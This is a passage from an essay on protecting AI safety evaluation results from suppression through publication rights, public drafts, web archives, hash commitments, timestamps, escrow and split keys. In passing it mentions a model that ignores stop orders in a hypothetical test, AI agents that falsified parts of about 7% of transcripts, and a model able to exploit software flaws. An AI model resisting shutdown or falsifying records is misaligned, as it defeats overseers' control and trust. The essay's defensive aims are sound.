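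Evaluators who lose access to a company can also lose their evidence. During their first visit, Wijk and colleagues wrote part of their draft at OpenAI, and the company sent it to their outside accounts the next morning, along with some supporting material. The transcripts stayed at OpenAI, and the final report notes several details that the investigators could not check after they left. If OpenAI had ended the arrangement before sending the draft, the investigators might have had very little to publish. A contract should therefore let evaluators keep their notes and drafts. Confidentiality duties often continue after a contract ends, so the right to publish what evaluators found before then has to continue too.

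### Evaluator standards and the White House accord

In a technical report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says that outside assessments can help confirm a developer's safety claims, add independence to the methods and supply missing expertise. An evaluator could do all of this in a private memo to the developer, so a developer can commit to outside assessment without committing to publish the results.

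Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI over its publishing constraints, and colleagues from 27 other institutions have since proposed a system of audits for AI companies. Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Financial auditing offers a possible compromise on publication. An auditor's working papers stay private, but a listed company has to publish the auditor's opinion with its accounts. An AI auditor could similarly publish its conclusion and a redaction statement while keeping the developer's secrets. The comparison is limited because accountants check accounts against established rules, which, as Cotra points out, AI does not yet have.

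On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, as Anthropic describes it, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company could keep a promise to hire an auditor by choosing one that reports only to its managers. Anthropic's promise that METR will publish goes further, but it does not bind the other five companies.

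The government may not fill the gap. In August, it did not plan to publish its framework for testing new models, according to Fortune (2026). If officials treat the accord's standards the same way, outsiders won't know what the auditors are supposed to check, let alone what the companies allow them to publish.

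## Releasing drafts before the final version can be stopped

An evaluator may know a result months before the report is finished. During that time, the developer can end the evaluator's access or a new government can close the project, even if the evaluator has a contractual right to publish. If the evaluator has already released a draft, blocking the final version won't hide the finding.

A draft also lets readers see what changes later. Suppose the evaluators in the stop-order test publish a draft stating that the model carried on in 12 of 100 trials, but the final version says only that it "occasionally" carried on. Anyone can compare the two and ask why the number was removed. Without the draft, nobody outside would know to ask. There may be a good reason for the change, since reviewers do find mistakes in drafts.

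### How drafts reach readers

| Form | Who releases it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment draft | The body in charge of the study, usually on a schedule | That body can postpone or cancel it |
| Preprint (a paper posted online before a journal reviews it) | The authors | A sponsor's contract may forbid it |
| Draft circulated to many reviewers | Whoever organises the review | Reviewers may have to keep it confidential |
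| Leak | Anyone with a copy | The leaker may be punished, and the copy may be out of date |

Circulating a draft helps only if some of the people who receive it are willing to speak up. The Atomic Energy Commission showed its reactor accident drafts to a trade group's committee, whose chairman wanted Congress to get a brief letter instead.

### The 2017 climate report

Thirteen federal agencies prepared the Climate Science Special Report, the first volume of an assessment that US law requires every four years. The report concluded that human activity was the main cause of recent warming, which contradicted the position of the Trump administration, in office since January 2017.

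That August, the New York Times reported that scientists feared the administration would suppress the report, and posted a draft it thought was unreleased. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, had downloaded that draft in January from the Environmental Protection Agency's website, where it was open for public comment, according to Fox News' *Debate over leaked climate change report released by NYT* (2017). The агency removed the draft after the comment period, but the archived copy stayed up. Katharine Hayhoe, one of the report's authors, noted that anyone could have read it during the comment period, but few did.

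The Times then posted a newer draft, *Climate science special report* (Wuebbles, Fahey and Hibbard, 2017), which was awaiting final clearance. There was some reason to worry about that clearance, since ProPublica's *Trump has broad power to block climate change report* described signs that the administration would have a "red team" of scientists challenge the draft's premises.

The government published the final report on November 3, 2017. David Fahey, a government scientist and a lead author, said it "says what scientists want it to say", according to BuzzFeed News' *The Feds Just Approved A Report Confirming That Humans Cause Global Warming*. All the leaked draft's major findings were unchanged, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Climate Science Report Receives Varied Levels of Interest*. A reader who compared only the lengths might have suspected heavy cuts, because the draft had 669 pages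 and the final version 477.

It is hard to know how much the drafts contributed to this. Paul Bledsoe, a former Clinton White House official, thought Trump's staff had judged that suppressing the report would cause a bigger "firestorm" than its findings would (Eos' *Experts ponder why administration released tough climate report*). If so, the drafts probably helped, because they had already shown the public what the administration would be suppressing. But Rosina Bierbaum, who once ran the White House science office, said its political leaders had made clear early on that they had no interest in interfering. In that case the report would have come out anyway.

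### The alcohol study

The Alcohol Intake and Health Study is a better test because its authors say the government refused to publish the final report. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) commissioned the study in 2022, under President Biden, to inform new dietary guidelines. The existing guidelines set a limit of two drinks a day for men and one for women.

HHS posted a draft of *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study* on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump's second inauguration. In it, Shield, Keyes and colleagues (2025) estimated that people who have more than seven drinks a week face a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from alcohol use, and that the risk rises to 1 in 100 above nine drinks. Within a week, the physicians' newsletter I.M. Matters (2025) had reported these figures.

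After the comment period, the authors made minor revisions, mostly to explain the results to non-experts, and sent HHS the final report in March. They heard nothing until August, when they learned that the administration did not intend to publish the study in any form, according to a Vox article reposted by the Alcohol Research Group, where one of them works. Robert Vincent, the official who had commissioned the study, lost his job in mass layoffs in April 2025. He told Scientific American (2026) that people in and around the industry, and others inside HHS, had urged him to "kill this thing". The draft was still on the agency's website in June 2026.

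Ungar and Swenson report in *A Biden-era study told Americans to drink less alcohol* (2026) that HHS denies sidelining the study and says the department considered it alongside other evidence. There was a real scientific disagreement. A second report for the government, by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, suggested that moderate drinkers were healthier than people who didn't drink. That report compared overall death rates, whereas the HHS study counted only deaths attributable to alcohol (*Health risks of alcohol accelerate after one drink a day, study finds*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This disagreement could justify giving the HHS study less weight in the guidelines, but it does not explain why the department would refuse to publish it.

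The authors had always planned to publish in a journal too, and they did so in June 2026 with *Alcohol Intake and Health Study* (George, Naimi and colleagues, 2026). The draft had given readers the study's main results nearly 17 months earlier, but those results did not make it into the guidelines. The new edition, released in January 2026, advises Americans to drink less and sets no daily limit.

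HHS has pointed out that the journal article added authors, analysis and policy recommendations to the draft, according to an Associated Press story carried by Action News Jax. Because the draft is public, readers can check how much the results changed. The later figures below come from HealthDay's *Study offers new benchmark for health risks tied to alcohol consumption* (2026).

| | Draft, January 2025 | Journal article, June 2026 |
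|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 6 | 25 |
| Weekly drinks above which the risk of dying from alcohol reaches 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 6.5 for men, 7 for women |
| Weekly drinks above which it reaches 1 in 100 | 9 | 8.5 |

The extra work moved these thresholds by half a drink a week at most. That doesn't prove they are right, because the same core team produced both sets of figures. Neither text is exactly the one that HHS received in March 2025.

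### Two projects without a public draft

The National Nature Assessment was meant to describe the state of US lands, waters and wildlife. President Biden announced it in April 2022, and President Trump rescinded the effort on his first day back in office. By then the public had seen only outlines of the chapters, open for comment until November 4, 2024 (Interior Department's *Draft Outline for the First National Nature Assessment* (2024)). An outline shows which topics a report will cover, but it contains no findings to preserve.

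On January 30, 2025, the project's director, Phil Levin, told the team that their work had been discontinued. The same day, he wrote to the authors from a personal account that the work was "too important to die", according to a New York Times article reposted by Mulcahy's Miscellany (2026). Most of the authors stayed on. They renamed the project the Nature Record and got funding from the Resources Legacy Fund, according to Newsjunkie's *Nature Record*.

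In March 2026 they published a full draft of 868 pages. It was open for comment until May 30 (University of Georgia's *Putting America’s nature on the record*, 2026). They planned to publish the final version by the end of the year (OPB's *Trump canceled the National Nature Assessment first announced in Seattle*, 2026).

The assessment survived because its authors were willing to continue and found funding. The public still waited more than a year after the cancellation for a draft, and has no earlier one to compare it with. AI evaluators might not be able to continue after a cancellation. If a developer withdrew an unreleased model halfway through a test, the evaluators could not finish the trials, even as volunteers.

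The public learned even less from NIST's AI exercise in Arlington, because no draft was public when the agency held back the report. One participant later confirmed on a personal page, *unofficial publication*, that the report describing the testers' exploits had never been published, and welcomed WIRED's story about it, which appeared in August 2025, ten months after the exercise. A participant's account can confirm that a report exists, but it doesn't let readers check the results or see whether officials later changed the text.

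### What early release can cost

Mistakes and misunderstandings can spread before reviewers catch them. National Geographic's *How much alcohol is safe to drink* cites the alcohol study's early figures but describes deaths from alcohol as "all-cause mortality", which means deaths from any cause. The revisions for non-experts might have prevented this kind of confusion if HHS had published them. Authors can reduce the problem by labelling every page as a draft, linking to later versions and listing what they changed, though some people will still quote the old numbers.

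Officials can also dismiss the text as only a draft. In August 2017 the White House press secretary declined to comment on "any draft report" about the climate before its scheduled release. The House Oversight Committee (2026) considers the alcohol study biased because of its authors' earlier work and affiliations, and recommended that it be "left in its interim draft form" and kept out of the guidelines. An outside review, such as the National Academies' *Review of the Draft U.S. National Assessment by The Nature Record* (2026), makes a draft harder to dismiss. An official who calls something only a draft also admits that it exists, while the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept its drafts private, could deny that they existed.

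A public draft gives opponents something specific to attack. The alcohol industry campaigned against the study after the draft came out, and Vincent thinks the study's openness helped make it a target. But the industry had been circulating complaints about the authors since 2023, well before the draft existed, so keeping the draft private would probably not have prevented the industry's opposition.

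The contractual problem is more serious for outside evaluators. The veto in Betty Dong's contract covered any release of her data, so posting a preprint would have exposed her to the same lawsuit as publishing in JAMA. Before starting work, an evaluator should therefore negotiate the right to release drafts as well as the final report. Someone who leaks a draft without that right may lose their job or face legal action.

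Some drafts contain dangerous details, and nobody can reliably recall a draft once it is online. The archived copy of the climate draft outlasted the original page. That was useful, but it would be harmful if the text explained how to defeat a model's safeguards. Authors in a hurry may miss some of these instructions when removing them, so someone else should check the draft before release, with permission to remove hazardous instructions but not results.

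### Setting the date before the results are known

If authors need permission to release a draft, an official can block it by not replying. In March 2025, HHS's silence was enough to keep the final alcohol report off the department's website. If a release date is agreed in advance, the draft comes out on that date unless someone objects for a reason the agreement allows.

It is easiest to agree on a release date before the first trial, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing. For the stop-order test, the contract and the public register could both give a release date for the draft of 30 days after the planned last trial. The developer would have the first 14 of those days to identify dangerous material from an agreed list. The evaluators would then post the draft on a site the developer doesn't control, even if the developer had not replied.

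Fixing the date years ahead also makes it harder to accuse researchers of timing a draft for political reasons. The House Oversight Committee complained that releasing the alcohol draft immediately before the change of government limited oversight by officials who might disagree with it. The committee's own evidence partly undermines this complaint. Minutes from March 2023 show that staff expected the dietary recommendations to be finished by the end of 2024, so a draft in mid-January looks late rather than rushed. But that target was internal, and if HHS had announced the date in 2023, the committee would have had less reason to suspect that the election determined it.

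A release date doesn't help if the project ends first, as the nature assessment did. Evaluators can limit the loss by releasing results in stages, for example with an interim draft after 50 of the 100 trials. If the model had ignored 6 stop orders by then, its true failure rate would probably be between 6% and 24%. This range is wider than the 7% to 20% from the full test, but all of it is above the developer's 5% limit. The contract should also fix when the interim draft is released, because anyone who could choose the timing after seeing the scores could wait for results that suited them.

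## Archives, hashes and timestamps

Whoever runs a website can delete a report or draft published there, or replace it with a softer version. Readers therefore need copies that survive deletion, and proof that a copy is unaltered and existed by a certain date. Archives provide the copies, and cryptographic hashes and timestamps provide the proof. Both are needed, because an archived report may still be a forgery, and a hash can authenticate a file only if somebody has kept it.

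### How copies outlast the original

A web archive uses a crawler, a program that visits pages, saves what it finds and records the date. Anyone can also ask the Internet Archive to save a particular page. In the stop-order test, the evaluators could have the page with their report saved as soon as the developer posts it, and readers could later compare the saved page with the developer's current one. Crawlers can't reach pages behind a password, often fail on interactive ones, and may miss a page that its owner deletes after a day.

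A permanent identifier can keep links to a document working when a library reorganises its website. The library gives the document a fixed name and updates the record of where that name leads whenever it moves the file. Journal articles have DOIs, and many library collections use ARKs, such as the one in the address of the Online Archive of California's guide to Stanton Glantz's papers. An identifier doesn't preserve the document, and it stops working if the file moves and nobody updates the record.

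### Saving US government pages and data

Libraries and research groups have copied US federal websites around every presidential election since 2004, according to the National Archives' *Announcing the 2024 End of Term Web Archive Initiative* (2024). The Internet Archive (2025) reported that the latest round had collected more than 500 terabytes, including over 100 million web pages, by early February 2025. *End of Term 2024 Dataset* (Alam and Phillips, 2026) puts the finished collection at 2.29 petabytes (2,290 terabytes) after compression.

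Six institutions gathered the material between September 2024 and April 2025. The National Archives and the Library of Congress are partners in the project, but none of the six collectors is a federal agency, so a new administration can't simply order them to stop. Anyone can search the pages or download the files in bulk and keep a copy. The End of Term Web Archive has since started accepting suggestions for another collection of government pages and data from 2025.

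In February 2025, the Library Innovation Lab (2025) at Harvard Law School's library released copies of more than 311,000 datasets listed on data.gov, the federal data catalogue. They took up 16 terabytes, and the lab planned to add new ones daily. By October the collection had grown to 17.9 terabytes, and the lab had made it searchable. The lab uses digital signatures so that people who get a copy elsewhere can check that it matches Harvard's.

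That same month, WIRED reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had deleted posts about AI from Lina Khan's time as chair. One was called "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm". The agency gave no explanation, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports at least three such removals, including that of a post about AI models that anyone can download, and says the FTC removed some 300 other posts in March 2025.

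The FTC could have left the AI posts online with a note that they no longer reflected its policy, even though they were staff commentary more than test results and new leaders don't have to keep promoting their predecessors' opinions. The End of Term crawl began while Khan was still in charge, so it had a chance to save the posts. If an agency published a test report and deleted it between crawls, there might be no copy left.

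### How a library kept the tobacco papers

Glantz gave the Brown and Williamson papers to the library of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) partly because his office was too small for all the people who wanted to see them. The library could admit only one reader at a time, so its deputy director, Karen Butter, suggested scanning the papers onto a CD-ROM, and the library later decided to put them on the web too (Wiener 1996, in *The Nation*).

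Brown and Williamson learned in January 1995 that the library had the papers. It demanded that the library return them, close them to the public and hand over a list of everyone who had read them. The library refused, and the company sued. It also sent investigators to watch who went into the reading room. Under this pressure the library agreed to close the collection until the court ruled, and in February the two sides moved the papers to the campus police office.

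Brown and Williamson argued that the papers were stolen property. But the company still had the originals, so in effect it was asking the court to stop the university from publishing information, which US courts rarely do. Wiener thinks the university's case would have been much weaker if Glantz had kept the box in his office. The university won, and on June 29 the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal. The library began putting the papers online within a day.

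The public had no access to the library's set for more than four months. The New York Times and other newspapers had obtained some of the papers separately, so Brown and Williamson could not have recovered every copy even if it had won.

Lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions more pages on their own websites and in public depositories, but only for a limited time. The companies could have taken the pages down in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*. UCSF used the grant to build its own archive, which opened in 2002. The companies supplied the first 40 million pages through the states' attorneys general, and the library then collected more from the companies' websites, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

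A court order extended the companies' duty to maintain their websites until September 2021. The depository in Minnesota closed when that duty ended. *Tobacco documents* (Glantz, 2021) reports that before that, library staff had compared UCSF's records with those of the companies and the depository, and had identified the few items still missing. The library now also covers several other industries. By May 2025 it held about 24 million documents, or 136.5 million pages (Glantz, 2025, *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*).

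### Takedowns, copyright and relying on one archive

Someone who wants a finding to disappear can also pressure the archive, often with a copyright claim. Works by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States, which makes government pages easy to copy. An AI developer's system card is copyrighted, and an evaluation contract may give the developer the copyright in the evaluator's report too.

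Under US law, the copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a website that hosts other people's uploads. A host that removes the material promptly is protected from liability, so it has little reason to contest the notice. If the uploader objects, the host can restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Copyright covers a report's wording but not its facts, so a newspaper could still write that the model ignored 12 of 100 stop orders. Evaluators can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the copyright and publishing under an irrevocable licence that lets anyone copy the report.

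Some removals are justified, for example when internal company papers contain medical details or home addresses. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *IDL Policies* includes rules on privacy and takedowns. An archive that removes a document should leave a dated notice in its place so that readers know something is missing.

Archives can also run out of money or suffer technical failures. The UCSF Industry Documents Library asks for donations because traditional funding does not cover many of its server and infrastructure costs. In October 2024 a cyberattack took the Internet Archive offline for several days. An institution with different managers and funders should therefore hold at least one copy, preferably in another country, where the same court order would not apply.

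### Proving what a report said before its release

If two archives hold different versions of a report, a hash published at the time can show which one is the original. An evaluator can also publish a hash long before the report itself. Suppose the developer in the stop-order test needs 90 days to fix the fault, and the evaluators agree to wait. They can still commit themselves on the first day:

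1. They put a long random number at the top of the file that contains the report.
2. They compute the file's hash.
3. They publish the hash somewhere that neither they nor the developer can edit.
4. After 90 days they publish the whole file, including the random number. Anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches.

The published value is c = H(r ‖ m), where m is the report, r is the random number, ‖ means joining the two and H is the hash function. Cryptographers call c a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly produce a different report that matches c.

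The random number stops people from using the hash to check guesses about the result. Suppose the evaluators hash only the sentence "The model ignored 12 of 100 stop orders". A competitor who knows the wording can compute the hash for every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A 256-bit random number has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. The evaluators must keep the number secret until release and not lose it, because without it they can't prove that the hash matches the sentence.

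Anthropic uses hashes in a similar way for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a model that could find and exploit such flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers instead published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

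Anthropic's public list had grown to 7,349 hashes by November 2, 2026, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash and does not include a random number. The omission matters less here than it would for the stop-order result, because each entry includes a technical description that outsiders would struggle to guess word for word.

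Anthropic also specifies the exact format of the file, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces between them. Otherwise a harmless change, such as saving the file in another program, would produce a different hash. The company keeps a hash on the list even if it withdraws the entry or takes down a report it has already released. Readers can then see that a report existed, though they may no longer be able to read it.

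### One hash for 1,024 documents

An evaluator with many documents can cover all of them with one published value by using a hash tree. With four documents, it would hash each one together with its own random number to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, and then combine these in pairs:

- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)
- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The evaluator publishes only the root. To prove later that the third document was included, the evaluator releases that document and its random number, along with h4 and h12. A reader computes h3 from the document and its random number, combines it with h4 to get h34, and then combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the published root, the document was in the original set.

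The proof for four documents needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. Pairing the hashes of 1,024 documents leaves 512 after the first round, 256 after the second, and a single root after the tenth. Ten hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each, are therefore enough to prove that any one document is included. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

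Each document needs its own random number because the proof for one reveals the hash of its neighbour. Without the number, a reader who received h4 could try to guess the fourth document's result.

A hash tree would suit a developer that has to keep records of its AI agents but doesn't want to publish them. The developer could publish one root every hour, then later release the records of a particular incident and prove that it hadn't altered them since publishing the root. Competitors couldn't tell from the roots how many agents it was running, because a root has the same length whether it covers ten records or ten million.

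### Proving the date

A date that the author supplies is weak evidence. Anthropic says the "date committed" on its list comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A reader can get better evidence of when Anthropic had a particular report from the earliest copy of the list in a web archive that includes the report's hash.

A trusted timestamp is more precise. The evaluator sends the hash to a timestamping authority, a service that adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back. The authority never sees the report. Anyone can later check the signature, which shows that the file existed by the stated time, though it may be much older. Readers have to trust the authority's honesty and its clock, so an evaluator with an important finding should use two unrelated authorities.

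Signatures can also become easier to forge as cryptography ages. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. Anyone who may need a timestamp in twenty years should therefore renew it with a newer signature method while the old one is still sound. Printing the hash in a newspaper gives it a date that doesn't depend on a signature.

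Another way to prove a date is to use a public append-only log, where people can add entries but nobody can secretly remove them. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Each of its logs is a hash tree, and the log's operator publishes a new root as the tree grows. A short consistency proof shows that the new tree still contains all the old entries unchanged. If the operator deletes an entry, the proof fails for anyone who kept an earlier root. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

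Certificate Transparency covers billions of certificates, so such logs almost certainly work at a large scale. But major browsers enforce its use by rejecting certificates that are not in a log, and nobody yet rejects an AI safety report for not being in one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a log of this kind for funding decisions, with timestamps that would let an applicant check that nobody rewrote an evaluation after a dispute began.

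*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log run by the organisation under scrutiny can provide evidence of tampering, but readers still have to trust that organisation. An AI developer should therefore keep its own log and also send the root hashes to an outside one.

### What a hash cannot prove

A hash doesn't show that a report is true, because the record could have been false before anyone hashed it. For example, Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

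A hash also doesn't show that a set of reports is complete. A dishonest developer could write in one report that its model passed and in another that it failed, publish both hashes, and later reveal only the report it prefers. Counting the hashes whose files haven't been revealed doesn't show how many reports were withheld, because some of those files may be duplicates or meaningless. A public register helps if it allows only one hash per registered test and sets a date for revealing the report.

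A hash can't be turned back into a report, which is its most serious limit for a reader. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as a reader can tell before release, the files behind their hashes "could be empty." If a developer deletes the only copy of a report, the hash can't help anyone find out what it said. Someone else has to hold the text as well. If the report is too sensitive to publish, an archive can store an encrypted copy while several people outside the developer each keep part of the key.

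## Escrow: leaving findings with a third party

An encrypted report is useful to the public only if somebody eventually decrypts it. Evaluators can arrange this through escrow, which means leaving the report with a third party who must release it on a stated date or after a stated event (the release trigger). A developer that wants to suppress the finding then has to stop the third party as well as the evaluators.

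Businesses already use escrow for software. A customer that licenses custom software may be unable to repair it without the source code, the version that programmers read and edit. The supplier can leave this code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or another agreed event occurs. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes this practice as widespread and proposes a similar system for complaints of harassment and other wrongdoing.

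A customer in a software escrow knows about the deposit and wants it, so they will take action if the escrow agent fails to release it. The people who would want to read a deposited safety report may not know that it exists. The evaluators should therefore announce the deposit in a public register and give someone, such as their funder, the right to sue the agent for not releasing it.

### From deposit to release

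An escrow for the stop-order test would have five steps:

1. The evaluators deposit the report, the records of all 100 trials and written instructions for release.
2. The holder verifies that the files open and that nothing is missing.
3. The holder keeps the deposit secret and safe from loss.
4. The agreed date arrives, or the holder confirms that the agreed event has happened.
5. The holder publishes the deposit or sends it to the recipients named in the instructions.

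Verification matters because nobody else may look at the files for years. A software escrow agent can compile the source code to see whether the program runs. Similarly, the holder of the stop-order report can check the files against the register, count the 100 trials and recalculate the 12 failures.

Incident logs are harder to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows that if an agent and the team running it write their own log, an auditor can't distinguish a complete log from one that leaves out an action. A separate record, such as one kept by a gateway that the agent's messages pass through, can expose the omission. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents' message board served this purpose.

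Ayres and Unkovic would let the holder refuse to forward a complaint it thinks was made in bad faith. This protects people from false accusations, but it also gives a developer's lawyers a decision to contest just before release. The holder of an evaluation report can avoid this by doing all its checking when the report is deposited.

Ayres and Unkovic would also let depositors bring a release forward at any time, but tentatively favour stopping them from withdrawing a deposit for the first year or two. The ban on withdrawal could have helped Betty Dong. If a copy of her thyroid paper had already been in escrow, it would have come out even after she withdrew the paper from the journal. Her contract probably forbade such a deposit, though.

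### Choosing the release trigger

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 90 days after the last trial | The model may launch first |
| Deployment | The day customers can first use the model | The developer may use it only internally |
| Incident | A regulator confirms that the model caused harm | The warning comes too late for the first victims |
| Depositor's dismissal | The depositor misses two monthly check-ins | Illness or a lost password can set it off |
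| Matching deposits | Three employees report the same fault | The others may never come forward |

A fixed date is the most dependable trigger for publishing the findings, because the holder only has to check the date. Deployment is more relevant to the people at risk, but the agreement has to define it carefully. Otherwise the developer could avoid the trigger by releasing the model under another name or calling the launch a preview.

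An incident trigger should not depend on the developer admitting the incident, since that would give the developer another reason to stay quiet. A developer may also be slow to recognise an incident, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face attack.

A dismissal trigger protects against retaliation meant to silence someone. Ayres and Unkovic describe a website that assumed users had died if they stopped logging in, and then sent their messages. An escrow could likewise release a finding if the depositor goes silent and can't be reached. But a dismissal trigger has little to do with danger to the public, because the finding stays secret for as long as the company keeps the employee. An employee who mentions the deposit while negotiating to keep a job may also be accused of blackmail.

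It is safest to set several triggers and release the report at whichever comes first. For the stop-order test, these could be the model's launch, a confirmed incident and a date 90 days after the last trial. The date guarantees that the report is released even if the developer never launches the model.

### Waiting for a matching deposit

An allegation escrow holds a complaint until other people make similar ones. It is meant for people who are afraid to be the first or only one to speak. People who use it don't know whether anyone has complained before them, so they are less likely to copy an earlier complaint.

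Many complaints held in escrow until others match them are never released. In Ayres and Unkovic's simulation of harassment at a university, nearly 75% of deposits remained unmatched when release required two complaints, and 97.1% when it required three. They call the model crude, and the percentages depend on guesses about how often victims complain. In another version, 70% of victims would have complained directly without an escrow. Adding one slightly reduced the number of investigations, because some of those victims deposited a complaint and waited. An AI escrow could do similar harm if evaluators used it for findings they were free to publish.

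*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes an escrow that also lets each depositor choose the minimum number of matches they require. Suppose five employees choose, in order, 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The escrow releases nothing until the fifth deposit, when there are four people willing to be part of a group of four. The employee who chose 2 may not understand the delay, which is one reason Ayres and Unkovic prefer a single number for everyone. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends setting that number at the smallest group that is safe for its members, because a lower number would expose them and a higher one would block releases for no benefit.

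Callisto, a US nonprofit, runs an allegation escrow for survivors of sexual assault at colleges. Colleges provided the original version to their students, and it sent both reports to the college once a second student named the same person (Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*). In the current version, survivors enter an identifier for the person they are accusing, such as a phone number or social media account. If two entries match, a lawyer explains the options to each survivor, and the survivors decide what to do.

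In Harris's *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)* (2023), DeTomasi, who heads Callisto, said that about 15% of entries in the pilot found a match. That left about 85% unmatched, somewhat more than in the two-complaint simulation, though some may have found a match later. Callisto's *Our Impact* mentions accounts in 49 states and some matches of three or more people, but gives no total.

Callisto also struggled to find funding. It first sold the service to the university offices that handle these complaints, but DeTomasi says this didn't work, partly because the offices lacked money. The economist Jennifer Doleac, in *spurring scalable innovation*, says more bluntly that universities don't want to pay for bad news. AI developers would have the same reason to avoid funding an escrow. Callisto came to depend on donations and nearly closed when they ran short. The entries stayed encrypted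 throughout, and Callisto later restored its tools. An escrow that may have to hold a report for ten years needs money set aside for the whole period and a successor to take over if it fails.

Psst, a nonprofit partly modelled on Callisto, accepts concerns from technology and government employees, including those at AI companies. It launched its online "safe" in January 2025. According to TIME, depositors can speak to a lawyer immediately or ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else raises a similar concern. When concerns match, AIWI explains, Psst's lawyers contact the depositors and ask whether they want advice on going forward together. Nothing is published as a result of the match alone.

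In its first year, Psst received about 100 requests for help, including submissions from 55 people through the safe, and found at least one match (GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*). Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer right away. So far Psst has been more useful as a source of legal advice than as an escrow, but one year is a short time to find matches.

Matching would be less useful for evaluation results than for harassment, because one set of test records can be convincing by itself. Matching also needs several people who know about the problem and describe it similarly enough for the system to link their reports. If one employee reports that a model "ignores stop orders" and another reports "shutdown failures", a system that compares exact words will miss the match. A looser system may combine unrelated complaints and release them too early.

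### Splitting the key between holders

A single holder can become afraid and refuse to release a report, or can leak it early. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), an analysis of whistleblowing through an intermediary, suggests making betrayal more costly or removing the intermediary. Another solution is to encrypt the report and split the key among n holders, so that any k of them can open it together but a smaller group learns nothing. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key this way.

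The simplest case has three holders, any two of whom can recover the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The evaluator picks a random number, here 4, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the key:

f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 11)

"Mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each holder receives one point on the line:

- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 11, which leaves 0.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 15, which leaves 4.
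- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 19, which leaves 8.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out f(0), which is the key. Holders 1 and 2 see the value rise by 4 in one step, so f(0) = 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 mod 11. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope and get f(0) = 4 − (2 × 4) = −4, or 7 again. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 8 in two steps, which gives the same slope and key.

One holder alone learns nothing about the key. Holder 2 knows that the line passes through 4 at x = 2, but for each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits. A real key is far too long to guess, and the arithmetic uses a prime much larger than 11. To require three holders instead of two, the evaluator uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

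Suppose there are five holders, and each has an 80% chance of releasing its share when the trigger occurs and a 5% chance of leaking it early. If they act independently and opening the report takes three shares, the chance of a successful release is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders cooperate. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 and 0.2 with 0.95 gives the chance of an early leak, about 0.1%. A single holder would succeed 80% of the time and leak 5% of the time, so splitting the key improves both figures.

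| Shares needed, out of five | Successful release | Early leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.00003% |

These results assume that the holders decide independently. Suppose instead that all five rely on the same funder and refuse exactly when the funder objects, which happens 20% of the time. They would then all refuse together, so release would succeed 80% of the time, the same as with one holder. An injunction, a court order forbidding release, would also stop all five at once if it covered them all. Even if the holders are otherwise independent, a 15% chance of such an order cuts the success rate from 94% to 80%.

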